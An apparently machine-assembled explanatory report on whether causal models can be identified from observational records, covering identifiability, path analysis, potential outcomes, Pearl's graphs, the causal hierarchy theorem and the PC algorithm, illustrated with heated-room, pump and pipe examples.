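# Can a causal model of a system be recovered from past measurements alone?

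## What would it mean to recover a causal model from records?

A causal model of a system describes which parts affect which others, in enough detail to predict what will happen when someone changes one of them. Engineers, economists and biologists all want such models, but they mostly have observational data, which are records made without deliberately setting any variable to learn about the system. Sensors in a building or a factory produce such records around the clock. The question is whether these records, however long, can determine the causal model, or whether part of it must come from elsewhere.

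An operator needs a causal model to predict the effect of changing something, but not just to forecast tomorrow's temperature. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, describes how planners now use forecasting software to estimate such effects. They enter the price schedule or machine setting they intend to apply, run the forecast again with a different plan, and treat the difference between the two forecasts as the effect of the plan. This is a what-if query, which asks a model how much a different input would change an output. Automatic controllers make these queries thousands of times a day. Wang (2026) points out in *ThermoForce* that a heating and cooling controller that plans ahead ranks its candidate actions by this predicted difference, and that a model can forecast the temperature well and still get the difference wrong.

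### A heated room

Take a room with an electric heater. A logger stores three numbers every minute: the heater's power in kilowatts, the outdoor temperature and the indoor temperature. Suppose that these equations truly describe how the numbers come about, with *t* counting minutes:

outdoor(t+1) = outdoor(t) + weather(t)

heater(t) = 0.08 × (20 − outdoor(t)) + wobble(t)

indoor(t+1) = indoor(t) + heater(t)/30 − (indoor(t) − outdoor(t))/300 + draught(t)

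Weather, wobble and draught are noise, meaning independent random disturbances. The heater follows a rule that gives more power on colder days. This rule doesn't depend on the indoor temperature; a thermostat's does, which makes everything below harder. The last equation describes how the room gains and loses heat. One kilowatt warms the room by a thirtieth of a degree per minute, and leakage cools it by a three-hundredth of a degree per minute for each degree it is warmer than the outdoors. When heating and leakage balance, the room is 10 degrees warmer than the outdoors for every kilowatt of heating.

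Building engineers use equations of this form in practice. *Identifying Grey-box Thermal Models with Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) fits one to home thermostat readings. It treats the building like an electric circuit, with one resistor for the whole shell, which leaks heat, and one capacitor for the interior, which stores it.

The three equations together are a structural causal model. Such a model has one equation per variable, which states how that variable is produced from its direct causes and noise, and which an intervention can replace. This last condition distinguishes the equations from ordinary regression formulas, which look similar on paper but summarise how recorded numbers go together. According to Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, a structural model, unlike a regression, defines what happens when somebody removes or replaces an equation.

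An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Suppose the operator overrides the rule and holds the heater at 2 kilowatts. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl this is do(heater = 2 kW), and its whole effect on the model is to swap out one line:

heater(t) = 2

The override doesn't affect the weather or how the room gains and loses heat. This assumes that the other equations stay the same, which Wang and colleagues call autonomy. The assumption can fail. If the occupants open a window once the room gets stuffy, the override has also changed the third equation.

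A causal graph is a diagram that shows the same information without the numbers. It has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. In the room's graph, arrows run from outdoor temperature to the heater, from outdoor temperature to indoor temperature, and from the heater to indoor temperature. The override deletes the arrow from outdoor temperature to the heater.

Ignoring noise, the rule sets the heater to 2 kilowatts only when it is −5 °C outside, and the room then settles at 15 °C. In the log, therefore, 2 kilowatts goes with a chilly room. But if the operator overrides the rule and forces 2 kilowatts on a mild day, with 10 °C outside, the room climbs to 30 °C. Across the whole log, the room is 2.5 degrees colder for each extra kilowatt, although each extra kilowatt makes the room 10 degrees warmer than it would otherwise have been. This mismatch arises because the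 outdoor temperature is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. Here the heater does affect the room, but the confounder is strong enough to reverse the apparent sign of the effect.

### Four things one might recover

"Recovering the model" of this room could mean at least four different things. This division roughly follows a table in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021), which ranks models from purely statistical to fully physical by the questions they can be used to answer.

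The least demanding task is to predict the next reading. This requires only a reliable summary of how later readings have followed earlier ones, and it works as long as the heater keeps following its rule. It doesn't require knowing whether the heater warms the room.

Finding the graph is a different task, which means establishing which arrows exist and which way they point. For example, the heater affects the indoor temperature, but the room does not affect the weather. An operator can learn from a correct graph which controls are worth adjusting, but not how much to adjust them.

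For many purposes the operator needs only the size of one effect, such as the 10 degrees per kilowatt, and can estimate it without recovering the rest of the model, such as what drives the weather. Wang and colleagues note that it is enough for the treatment to be as good as random among cases alike in the recorded background variables. In the room, this means that at a given outdoor and indoor temperature, the remaining variation in the heater's power must be unrelated to the draughts.

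The full physical mechanism is the hardest thing to recover. The room loses 100 watts for each degree of difference between inside and outside, but the log contains nothing about where the heat goes. The walls could lose 60 watts and the window 40, or the walls 80 and the window 20, and the three logged series would be identical. The split doesn't matter for choosing heater settings, but it does for deciding whether to install new glazing that halves the loss through the window. With the new glazing and the heater at 2 kilowatts, the room would settle 25 degrees above the outdoor temperature if the old window lost 40 watts per degree, and about 22 degrees above if it lost 20.

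The effect, the graph and the forecast can all be derived from a complete mechanism, but the mechanism can't be derived from them. In a table by Schölkopf and colleagues, the column for whether a model can be learned from data has a "yes" for the statistical model, at the bottom of the scale, and a question mark for every other kind.

### When more data does not help

We might be unable to answer a question from a log because the log is too short, in which case we can wait for more data, or because no amount of that kind of data would contain the answer.

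In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), the economist Tjalling Koopmans used a thought experiment to separate uncertainty due to limited data from uncertainty that more data cannot remove. He imagined having unlimited observations, so that the probability distribution behind them is known exactly. Anything still undetermined is then not due to sample size. He used the term identifiability for whether something can be determined under these conditions. This report calls a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a stated kind, together with stated assumptions, determine it uniquely.

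Koopmans's first example was a market in which only the price and the quantity sold are recorded. Buyers follow a demand equation, sellers follow a supply equation, and each recorded point is where the two lines cross. Koopmans imagined a prankster who knows both true equations, adds two-thirds of one to one-third of the other, and presents the result as the demand equation. Every observation satisfies the fake as well as the original, so no statistical analysis of the records can tell them apart. Koopmans then let rainfall affect supply but not demand. Any mixture now brings rainfall into the demand equation, where by assumption it does not belong. This makes the demand equation identifiable, but not the supply equation, because the prankster can still mix demand into it undetected.

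The room allows the same prank. Suppose the heater follows its rule exactly, with no wobble. Then the heater's power is just the outdoor temperature in other units, and someone could replace the third equation with this one:

indoor(t+1) = indoor(t) − (indoor(t) − 16 − 0.2 × outdoor(t))/300 + draught(t)

In this version the heater has no effect, and the room drifts towards a temperature that depends slightly on the weather. Substituting the heater rule into the true equation gives this same formula, so the two models always predict the same log and are called observationally equivalent. But under do(heater = 2 kW) with 10 °C outside, the true model gives 30 °C and the fake model gives 18 °C.

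So the next reading can be predicted perfectly from this log, but the size of the heater's effect and the graph cannot be identified, since the fake version lacks the arrow from heater to room. The log does determine how quickly the room returns to its settled temperature after a disturbance (about five hours to cover most of the distance), because both versions contain the same 300. Koopmans had a parallel case, in which the data determine the relative influence of this year's and last year's income on demand but not the influence of price.

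If the heater's power again varies around its rule, the effect becomes identifiable, because the log then includes minutes with the same weather and different power. Suppose draughts shift the room's temperature by about 0.05 degrees a minute. If the heater strays from its rule by 0.1 kilowatts, about 16 days of logging give the effect with a standard error of a tenth of its size. If it strays by 0.01 kilowatts, the same precision takes more than four years. More data can solve this problem, at least in theory, but Maclaren, in *Models, identifiability, and estimability in causal inference*, says it is a common mistake in the field to believe that whatever is identifiable can also be estimated.

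Real buildings come close to the case where heating does not vary independently of the weather. In *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021) observe that people heat when it is cold and cool when it is hot, so even several years of records contain almost nothing about heating in summer, for example. In *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022), the same group trained a standard neural network on data from a real building with three zones. Its average error over three-day forecasts was 1.27 degrees, against 1.79 for a simple physical model. The researchers then used the network to forecast temperatures with one zone heated, cooled, or left alone. The three forecasts were almost indistinguishable, and at times the heated zone came out cooler than the cooled one. They suspect that the building's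 controllers, which all aimed at the same comfortable range, had reacted to the weather so uniformly that the network could do without the heating data. They offered this explanation after the fact and did not test it separately, but it is what one would expect from the arithmetic of the room.

### What the engineers already know

In Koopmans's market, the extra knowledge was that rainfall does not affect demand. An economist has to supply that fact because no table of prices and quantities contains it. For a machine or a building, the corresponding knowledge often already exists in a design model, which is the engineers' description of the system, based on how it is built. It includes equations, schematics, component data and control logic. For the room, it would include the heater's rating, the construction of the walls, and the program that contains the number 0.08.

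A living cell has no design documents, and for an economy at most the laws and institutions are written down. Koopmans listed the sources from which economists take their structural equations, and they include introspection and interviews about people's motives as well as legal rules and technology. Experts start with more knowledge of an engineered system. *Causal discovery in a complex industrial system* (Mogensen, Rathsman and Nilsson, 2024), which uses data from the refrigeration plant of a particle accelerator, points out that experts know how such a system was put together, so they know at least part of its causal structure before anyone looks at a measurement.

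Even a little of this knowledge can determine an effect that the log alone leaves uncertain. In the earlier example of the heater that follows its rule exactly, the log was consistent with both a working heater and a useless one. Physics requires that leakage depend on the *difference* between indoor and outdoor temperature, so the two must enter the third equation with equal and opposite weights. In the true equation, both weights are a three-hundredth in size. In the fake, the outdoor temperature has a fifth of the weight it should have, so the requirement rules out the fake, along with every other mixture of its kind. With this requirement added, the same log fixes the heater's effect at 10 degrees per kilowatt.

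The answer is then reliable only if the requirement holds. Suppose warm days are also sunny, and sunshine through the window adds 20 watts of heat for each extra degree outdoors. Each extra degree then comes with more warming than leakage alone would produce. An engineer who fits the equation without allowing for the sun will get 7.5 degrees per kilowatt, and will still get 7.5 after another ten years of logging. Such surprises are normal. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) lists solar radiation, air flow, humidity and equipment capacity among the factors that determine what a changed setting will do, and warns that real buildings never behave exactly like their models.

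## What did Wright, Rubin and Pearl say must be added to the data?

When the heater always followed its rule, an engineer could calculate the figure of 10 degrees per kilowatt from the log only by adding a fact about leakage that the log doesn't contain. Sewall Wright, Donald Rubin and Judea Pearl did much to work out what kind of fact an analyst must add to records to calculate the size of an effect. Wright, an American geneticist, asked for a diagram of the causes. Rubin, a statistician, asked for an assumption about why some cases received a treatment and others did not. Pearl asked for a causal graph and gave rules for working out which effects can be calculated from the graph and the data together.

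### Wright's path coefficients

Wright wanted to know how much of the variation in guinea pigs' coat patterns came from heredity. A correlation between relatives was not enough, because it combines every connection between them. In papers from 1918 to 1934, he developed a way to divide the correlation among these connections. *Wright's path analysis* (Dong, 2024) reconstructs his method step by step.

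The researcher first draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, and measures every variable in units of its own standard deviation. Each arrow has an unknown path coefficient, which is the size of the direct effect in these units. The correlation between two variables equals a sum with one term for every path that connects them, and each term is the product of the coefficients along that path. Wright counted only paths that never go forwards along one arrow and then backwards along another, so a shared cause connects two variables but a shared effect does not. Each measured correlation gives one equation, and the researcher solves the equations for the coefficients.

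In the guinea-pig diagram, littermates resemble each other because of the heredity they get from each parent and the conditions they shared before birth. Wright used Mendel's laws to set the coefficients for the steps from parent to offspring. For a randomly mated stock, he found that heredity accounted for 42.2% of the variation in pattern and irregularities of development for 57.5%, with almost nothing left for the shared environment.

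### One set of correlations, two effects

Suppose a pump's log contains its speed X, the water temperature Z and the vibration of its casing Y. The correlation between Z and X is 0.6, between Z and Y 0.7, and between X and Y 0.8. Assume that speed and temperature both affect vibration, that vibration affects neither of them, and that nothing outside the log affects two of the three at once. Assume also that a control program runs the pump faster when the water is warm, so that an arrow runs from Z to X. With *a* for the direct effect of speed on vibration and *b* for that of temperature, Wright's rule gives two equations:

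0.8 = a + 0.6 × b

0.7 = b + 0.6 × a

The first equation has two terms because speed and vibration are connected both directly and through temperature, their common cause. Solving the equations gives a = (0.8 − 0.6 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.6²), or about 0.59, and b is about 0.34.

If the control program instead ignores the temperature, and friction in a fast-running pump warms the water, the arrow runs from X to Z. The equations, *a* and *b* stay the same. But speed now also affects vibration through the temperature, so its total effect is 0.59 + 0.6 × 0.34, or 0.80. If an operator raises the speed by one standard deviation, vibration should rise by 0.59 standard deviations in the first case and by 0.80 in the second, although the logs are identical.

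If an unrecorded factor, such as the demand for water downstream, affects both speed and vibration in the control program example, there are three unknowns but still only two equations. In one of the solutions, *b* is 0.7, the unrecorded factor contributes 0.38 to the correlation between speed and vibration, and speed has no effect on vibration.

Wright's 1931 paper *Statistical Methods in Biology* describes a real case of this kind. The psychologist Barbara Burks had tested the intelligence of about 100 children living with their own parents and 200 adopted children, along with their parents, and had graded their homes. An ordinary regression gave the home a coefficient of +0.35 for the adopted children and −0.13 for the others. Wright regarded both results as prediction formulas with no biological meaning. Children who live with their own parents get both their genes and their home from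 them, and Wright's simplest diagram for these families had five unknown coefficients but only four equations. He took the fifth equation from the adopted children, whose heredity he could assume to be unrelated to the home they grew up in. The home then had a positive effect in both groups. Wright could not have found this by analyzing only the children living with their own parents, because he needed data from families in which adoption had removed the connection between heredity and home.

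### Niles's objection

Henry Niles of Johns Hopkins University attacked the method in 1922. He followed the statistician Karl Pearson, who wanted science to replace the idea of causation with correlation, and he saw no real difference between the two. He also argued that nobody can draw in advance a simple diagram that truly represents how several variables act on one another, because every cause has causes of its own and a complete diagram would have to cover the whole universe. Niles gave examples in which the method seemed to produce impossible coefficients, but Dong points out that Niles had left the arrowheads off his diagrams.

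Wright replied to Niles in 1923 that he had "never made the preposterous claim" that his theory was a general formula for deducing causes. He held that the user has to know the causal relations beforehand, at least provisionally, and that the method combines this knowledge with the correlations. If the user is unsure of the causal diagram, the method shows what would follow from it. Niles answered that the mathematics seemed sound to anyone who granted the assumptions, "but I do not grant them." *Causal Modeling and the Origins of Path Analysis* (Denis and Legerski, 2006) reprints much of the exchange.

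A diagram can leave out causes as long as they are independent of one another, as Dong explains. In the pump example, this means that nothing unrecorded affects two of the three variables. Wright had no proof that such causes could be left out, so Niles's challenge was fair at the time. Niles was also right that the conclusions are only as good as the diagram, but Wright had never disputed that. They disagreed about whether anyone ever knows enough to draw one, though for heredity Wright had Mendel's laws.

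### Rubin's potential outcomes

Rubin's framework, which does not require a diagram, starts from units, such as patients or machines, and a treatment that each unit either gets or does not get. Every unit has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the value the outcome would take with the treatment, and Y(0), the value it would take without it. The treatment's effect on that unit is Y(1) − Y(0). Jerzy Neyman introduced this notation for randomised experiments in 1923, and Rubin extended it to observational data in 1974.

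Nobody can see both potential outcomes of one unit. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Wang and colleagues note that it makes causal inference a missing-data problem, since at least one outcome is always missing. The average effect over many units is easier to learn. If a coin flip decides which units get the treatment, the two groups differ only by chance before treatment, and the difference between their average outcomes estimates the average effect. In observational data, treatment was not assigned this way, so the groups may have differed systematically before treatment.

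Suppose the heated room has a boost button, and somebody decides each morning whether to press it. A log of 1,000 mornings contains the weather, the decision and the room's temperature at nine o'clock.

| Weather | Boost | Mornings | Average temperature at nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Yes | 400 | 19 °C |
| Cold | No | 100 | 16 °C |
| Mild | Yes | 100 | 24 °C |
| Mild | No | 400 | 21 °C |

Boosted mornings are 3 degrees warmer than unboosted ones in both cold and mild weather. The button looks useless in the overall averages, which are 20 °C with and without the boost, because most of the boosted mornings had cold weather and most of the others had mild weather. An analyst who compares mornings with the same weather, and then weights each kind of weather by how common it is overall, gets an effect of 3 degrees.

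This answer is correct under two conditions. Ignorability requires that, among mornings with the same weather, the decision to press the button is unrelated to the temperatures the room would have reached with and without the boost. In symbols, the treatment A is independent of Y(0) and of Y(1) given the background variables L. Overlap, also called positivity, requires that both decisions occur in every kind of weather. If somebody presses the button on every cold morning and never on a mild one, there are no mornings with the same weather but different decisions to compare, which is the same problem as with the heater that follows its rule exactly.

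An analyst can check overlap in this log by counting rows, but there is no such check for ignorability. Suppose people press the button on cold mornings mainly when they expect visitors, and the visitors' body heat would have brought the room to 18 °C on those 400 mornings even without the boost. The boost then adds only 1 degree on those mornings. The table stays the same, because the room never actually went without the boost on them, and logging 10,000 more mornings would not reveal the 18 °C either. Recording the number of visitors would solve this problem, but the same worry would arise with the next unrecorded factor. Without assuming ignorability, an analyst can often only narrow the effect to a range.

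The framework also assumes that the treatment comes in only one version and that treating one unit doesn't affect another. The second assumption matters for sensor logs, and it is why the example uses mornings as its units. Most of a disturbance to the room fades in about five hours, so yesterday's boost has almost no effect on this morning. But heat added in one minute is still there in the next, so using minutes as units would break the assumption.

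### Pearl's graphs

Pearl built on the work of the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, who asked in 1943 what the coefficient *a* means if y = ax + noise and, at the same time, x = by + noise. It is the change in y when x is set one unit higher, not the slope of y against x in the records. If *a* is 0.5, *b* is −1 and the two noises are independent and equally large, setting x one unit higher raises y by 0.5, but in the records y is on average 0.25 lower for every extra unit of x. *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (Pearl, 2014) says Haavelmo explained the coefficient by turning from "passive predictions" to a problem of "government planning". To predict what happens when a government holds national income at a chosen level, he changed the equation for income and kept those for consumption and private investment. Pearl's do(X = x) grew out of this procedure.

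With a causal graph, an analyst can work out which variables to compare like with like on. A back-door path from X to Y is a path between them that starts with an arrow pointing *into* X. Such a path can make the two vary together for reasons other than an effect of X. A set of variables L meets Pearl's back-door criterion if it contains nothing that X affects, even indirectly, and if it blocks every back-door path. The effect then follows from the adjustment formula:

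P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y = y | X = x, L = l) × P(L = l)

where the sum runs over all values *l* of L. Everything on the right-hand side comes from the observational data. This is the calculation that gave 3 degrees for the boost button, with the weather as L.

Whether holding a variable fixed blocks a path depends on the directions of the arrows. If the variable is a common cause or a link in a chain, holding it fixed blocks the path. If two arrows on the path point into the variable, the path is already blocked, and holding the variable fixed opens the path. For example, an alarm might ring for a faulty sensor or an overheated motor, which occur independently. Among the records in which the alarm is ringing, the motor is less likely to be overheated if the sensor is faulty. So an analyst who adds every available variable to a regression can create bias.

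The criterion also shows that adjusting for temperature is right for one of the two pumps and wrong for the other. If warm water makes the control program speed up the pump, temperature lies on a back-door path, and adjusting for it gives the correct 0.59. If the pump warms the water, temperature is an effect of speed, so there is no back-door path to block and the unadjusted 0.80 is correct.

An effect can sometimes be found even when no set of recorded variables blocks all the back-door paths. Pearl's do-calculus consists of three rules for rewriting an expression that contains a "do" until no "do" is left. They state when an analyst may drop an observation, treat an action like an observation, or drop an action. Imbens (2020), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, goes through Pearl's best-known example, in which an unrecorded gene affects both smoking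 and lung cancer. The graph assumes that smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, and that the gene has no effect on the tar. The effect of smoking on tar then has no confounder, and adjusting for smoking gives the effect of tar on cancer. Combining these two effects gives the effect of smoking on cancer.

Later researchers turned the rules into an algorithm. Wang and colleagues explain that, for a given graph without loops, the algorithm finds a formula for the effect whenever the graph and the observational data determine it, even if the graph includes unrecorded variables. When the algorithm fails, an assumption that the graph doesn't express can still make it possible to calculate the effect. For example, some studies that use instrumental variables assume that the effect is similar for everyone.

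The algorithm cannot test whether the graph is right. In the smoking example, the statistician David Freedman worried that the gene might affect the tar, or that smoking might cause cancer by another route. Either effect would add an arrow to the graph and make the formula wrong. Imbens raises hazardous working conditions as another concern.

### The case for potential outcomes

Imbens, an economist who has worked with Rubin, accepts that graphs display assumptions clearly and help with complicated models, but he thinks economists have good reasons to prefer potential outcomes. Some assumptions they rely on, such as that an incentive to take a treatment never discourages anyone from taking it, are easy to state in that notation but hard to draw. Most of their studies have few variables and use one of a handful of designs whose identification is well understood. Potential outcomes also suit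 effects that differ from person to person, and researchers who use them have given much practical advice on designing studies and estimating effects. He complains that the literature on graphs consists mostly of toy models.

Imbens also thinks that the hard part comes before the do-calculus is applied. One of Pearl's graphs is meant to show how fumigating soil against eelworms affects the harvest, when birds also affect the number of eelworms. Imbens adds two arrows, because birds might also eat the seeds, and fumigation might change what the birds have to eat. He writes that it is easy to argue for including an arrow but difficult to convince an audience that one should be left out. He allows that ruling out arrows may be easier in the physical sciences, where nobody's deliberate behaviour is involved. An engineer may be able to rule out an arrow because no pipe or wire connects two parts.

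Pearl answers, in a passage Imbens quotes, that "no mortal" can judge whether ignorability holds, even in simple problems. Ignorability is a statement about outcomes that never happened, whereas an expert drawing a graph can answer questions such as whether the water temperature affects the pump's speed. This seems right, but it doesn't make leaving arrows out of the graph any easier to defend. An unrecorded common cause of treatment and outcome invalidates the analysis in either notation.

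Rubin's potential outcomes and Pearl's graphs largely translate into each other. Wang and colleagues show how to read ignorability off a modified graph that includes the potential outcomes. But the two approaches differ in what they can express. Ignorability usually concerns a single effect, while a graph that leaves out no common causes gives all the effects among its variables. The average effect on those who actually took a treatment is easy to write with potential outcomes but cannot be written with Pearl's "do".

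### Freedman's doubts about path models

Freedman objected to how social scientists had used Wright's method. He writes in *Linear Statistical Models for Causation* that path models assume causation rather than infer it from association. Researchers who use them assume that a regression equation is also a structural one, and that its coefficients and errors would stay the same under an intervention, but fitting the equation to past measurements doesn't test either assumption.

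One of his examples is the British statistician Udny Yule's study of poverty in England between 1871 and 1891. Yule compared changes in the number of paupers with changes in the ratio of people on relief outside the poorhouses to people inside. In London his coefficient was 0.755 for the first decade and 0.324 for the second, and he concluded that relief outside the poorhouse increased poverty. But well-run parishes were both building poorhouses and reducing poverty, so the quality of the administration was a confounder. Yule knew of such difficulties, and in a footnote he asked his readers to replace "due to" with "associated with".

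Freedman also disliked standardised coefficients. His example was a spring that stretches by 1 centimetre per kilogram and whose length is measured with errors of about 1 centimetre. The path coefficient from weight to length is 0.71 if the weights have a standard deviation of 1 kilogram and 0.95 if it is 3 kilograms, even though the spring is the same. An engineer who computed path coefficients for a quiet month and a busy one could likewise conclude that a machine had changed when only its workload had. Wright knew this too, and used the unstandardised coefficient when he applied the effect of the home in adopted children to the other children.

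Some critics worry that an intervention may change the equations themselves. Pearl replies that they are asking the model the wrong question. If overriding the heater leads people to open a window, he says, the analyst should add the window to the model and ask about the override together with its side effects. This is good advice for an analyst who knows about the window, but the log of past mornings may contain no sign of it. Freedman thought causal inference was possible without experiments, but that it took many converging lines of evidence and a great deal of work, which a regression could not replace.

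He and Pearl agree on the main point. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, writes that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational studies cannot test. He notes that the influence of a Bayesian statistician's prior beliefs tends to fade as data accumulate, while a causal assumption matters just as much however many readings are taken.

Several causal assumptions taken together can still conflict with the data. If Z affects Y only through X, and there are no unrecorded common causes, then Z and Y must be independent among records with the same X. If they are not, at least one of these assumptions is false. The two pump diagrams can't be tested this way, because each has an arrow between every pair of variables and can reproduce any three correlations a log might contain. Freedman notes that the data do not constrain which way the arrows point in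 such a diagram.

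## How much causal structure does a joint distribution determine?

The two pump diagrams fit the same three correlations, but correlations only summarize the records. In Koopmans's thought experiment of unlimited data, an analyst knows the whole joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of values of the recorded variables. It is easier to see how much of the causal graph this distribution determines if we leave time out at first and consider thousands of identical machines, each measured once, so that the order of the records doesn't matter.

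### Three models with the same data

Let X and Y be two measurements, each expressed as a distance from its average in standard deviations. N₁, N₂ and H are independent noise terms with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The log contains only X and Y. Here are three structural causal models that could have produced it:

| Model | Equations | Mean of Y under do(X = 1) | Mean of X under do(Y = 1) |
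|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | X = N₁, Y = 0.8X + 0.6N₂ | 0.8 | 0 |
| Y causes X | Y = N₂, X = 0.8Y + 0.6N₁ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Hidden common cause H | X = 0.894H + 0.447N₁, Y = 0.894H + 0.447N₂ | 0 | 0 |

In every row, X and Y have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. These values fully determine a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, so the three models are observationally equivalent. In all of them, Y averages 0.8 among the records in which X is 1. But setting X to 1 gives Y a mean of 0.8 only in the model where X causes Y. In the other two models, the equation for Y doesn't contain X, so the mean of Y stays at 0.

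The effect could also have any other size, because the coefficients can be chosen to produce it without changing the variances or the correlation. For example, if X = 0.949H + 0.316N₁ and Y = 1.897H − X, the variances are still 1 and the correlation is still 0.8, but raising X by one unit now lowers Y by one unit.

Sood and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, give an example with yes-or-no variables. A person has a 50% chance of being sick today. A sick person has an 80% chance of going to the doctor tomorrow, and a healthy person has a 20% chance. A model in which visits to the doctor cause sickness fits these probabilities equally well, but it predicts that someone paid $100 to see the doctor has an 80% chance of being sick, when the correct figure is 50%.

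### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) proves that this kind of ambiguity is the normal case. Following Pearl, it sorts questions about a system into three levels. "Seeing" covers whatever can be calculated from the joint distribution, "doing" covers the results of interventions, and "imagining" covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, a driver who asks whether braking hard will avoid an accident is asking a "doing" question, and a driver who asks afterwards whether the hard braking prevented the accident is asking an "imagining" question (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026, *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*).

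The answers at the three levels can differ widely. In a made-up medical case from *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of the others. If everyone had to take it, 25% would survive, and if nobody could, 40% would. The drug helps patients with a natural resistance to the disease and harms the rest, and doctors prescribe it mostly for a symptom that only resistant patients have. About 2% of the patients who died without the drug would have lived if they had taken it.

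For a given system, a higher level "collapses" to a lower one if every model that agrees with the system on the lower level also agrees with it on the higher. According to the theorem, this almost never happens, meaning that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution over models has a collapse with probability zero. The theorem covers models without causal loops that have finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values.

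A joint distribution alone never determines the effects of interventions, because every causal model has an alternative with the same joint distribution and different effects. If some recorded variables affect others, the alternative can have a single hidden variable that produces all of them, with none affecting another. If no recorded variable affects another, the alternative can include an effect that doesn't change the joint distribution. For example, if treatment and recovery are unrelated in the records, and half the patients take the treatment and half recover, the treatment may be useless. But the records also fit a model in which each patient has two hidden coin flips and takes the treatment exactly when the two flips match. Patients recover if the first flip is heads, and the treatment would also cure those whose first flip is tails and second is heads. Those patients never take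 it, because their flips don't match. If everyone took the treatment, 75% would recover instead of 50%.

Knowing the result of every possible experiment (doing) does not generally determine what would have happened to the same individual under a different treatment (imagining). There are exceptions, such as systems without any randomness, but they are rare in the sense of the theorem. Suppose a treatment saves half of the patients, who would otherwise have died, and kills the other half, who would otherwise have lived. A randomised trial would find 50% survival with and without it, as it would if the treatment did nothing. No trial could therefore determine whether a patient who took it and died would have lived without it.

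The theorem covers the case where an analyst assumes nothing about the graph. With a known graph, Pearl's rules can still give many causal effects from observational data, and a partly known graph may be enough for some. Even without a graph, the data can rule out some answers. In the coin example, a quarter of the patients took the treatment and recovered, and they would also recover if everyone took it. Half of the patients did not take it, and anything from none to all of them might recover with it. The recovery rate if everyone took the treatment must therefore be between 25% and 75%.

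A more powerful learning method does not remove the limit. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) built structural causal models out of neural networks and proved that these can represent any system on all three levels, at least when the variables have finitely many values. But a network that matches the joint distribution perfectly can still give wrong answers about interventions, because other networks match it equally well and give different answers.

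Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, ask whether data could at least confirm the assumptions that would close the gap. They call a hypothesis statistically verifiable if there are tests whose chance of accepting it approaches 1 as data accumulate when it is true, and stays below a fixed limit when it is false. In a suitable mathematical space, the verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets, which are sets that include all points close enough to any of their members. The cases in which experiments would answer every counterfactual question form a meager set, which here contains no nonempty open set. So no assumption that would generally let us infer counterfactuals from experiments is verifiable, even if we could run every conceivable experiment. Ibeling and Icard also confirm that no joint distribution of observed variables determines all the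 effects of interventions.

### What independence can show

With three or more variables, a joint distribution can contain evidence about the directions of arrows. Suppose pipes A and B have separate pumps and join to form pipe C. The flows in A and B vary independently, each with variance 1, and the flow in C is their sum plus noise with variance 1. The flows in A and B are uncorrelated in the full log, but their correlation is −0.5 among records with the same flow in C, just as the two possible causes of the alarm became related once it was ringing. C is a *collider* between A and B, meaning that arrows from both sides point into it.

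Suppose a motor's load heats its winding, which in turn heats its casing. Load and casing temperature are correlated, but if nothing else connects them, they are independent among records with the same winding temperature. This is the opposite of the pattern in the pipes. The motor's pattern also fits two other graphs, one in which the casing heats the winding and the winding temperature affects the load, and one in which the winding temperature affects both the load and the casing temperature.

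Graphs that imply the same independencies form a Markov equivalence class. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, gave a simple test for whether two graphs belong to the same class. As stated in *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026), two graphs are in the same class if and only if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same "v-structures", which are colliders whose two causes are not linked. The graph of the joined pipes is the only one in its class, and the motor's graph shares its class with two others.

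The size of the equivalence class depends on the system. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, found that the classes are often very small for the random graphs that researchers commonly use in simulations. But a chain of 50 variables without colliders belongs to a class of 50 graphs, because all the arrows could lead away from any one of the variables. A production line in which each stage affects only the next is such a chain.

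### The PC algorithm, step by step

The PC algorithm, named after the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, searches for the equivalence class by testing for independence. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, describe the procedure, which for the three pipes goes as follows:

1. Draw a line without arrowheads between every pair of variables, which gives a triangle.
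2. Test each pair for independence. A and B are independent, so remove the line between them.
3. Test each remaining pair again with the third variable held fixed. A and C are still dependent at a given flow in B, and so are B and C at a given flow in A. Both lines stay.
4. Look for two unlinked variables that both have a line to the same third variable. A and B both have a line to C, and the test that separated them did not hold C fixed. Draw both arrows into C.

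The last step works because A and B would be dependent in the full log if C were their common cause or a link in a chain between them. For the motor, the algorithm removes the line between load and casing only in step 3, when it holds the winding temperature fixed. The winding is therefore not a collider, so the algorithm returns two lines without arrowheads.

One arrow can determine the direction of another line. Suppose pipe C feeds a tank, D, and the level in D is independent of the flows in A and B once the flow in C is known. If the arrow ran from D to C, C would be a collider between A and D, and holding C fixed would make them dependent, so the arrow must run from C to D.

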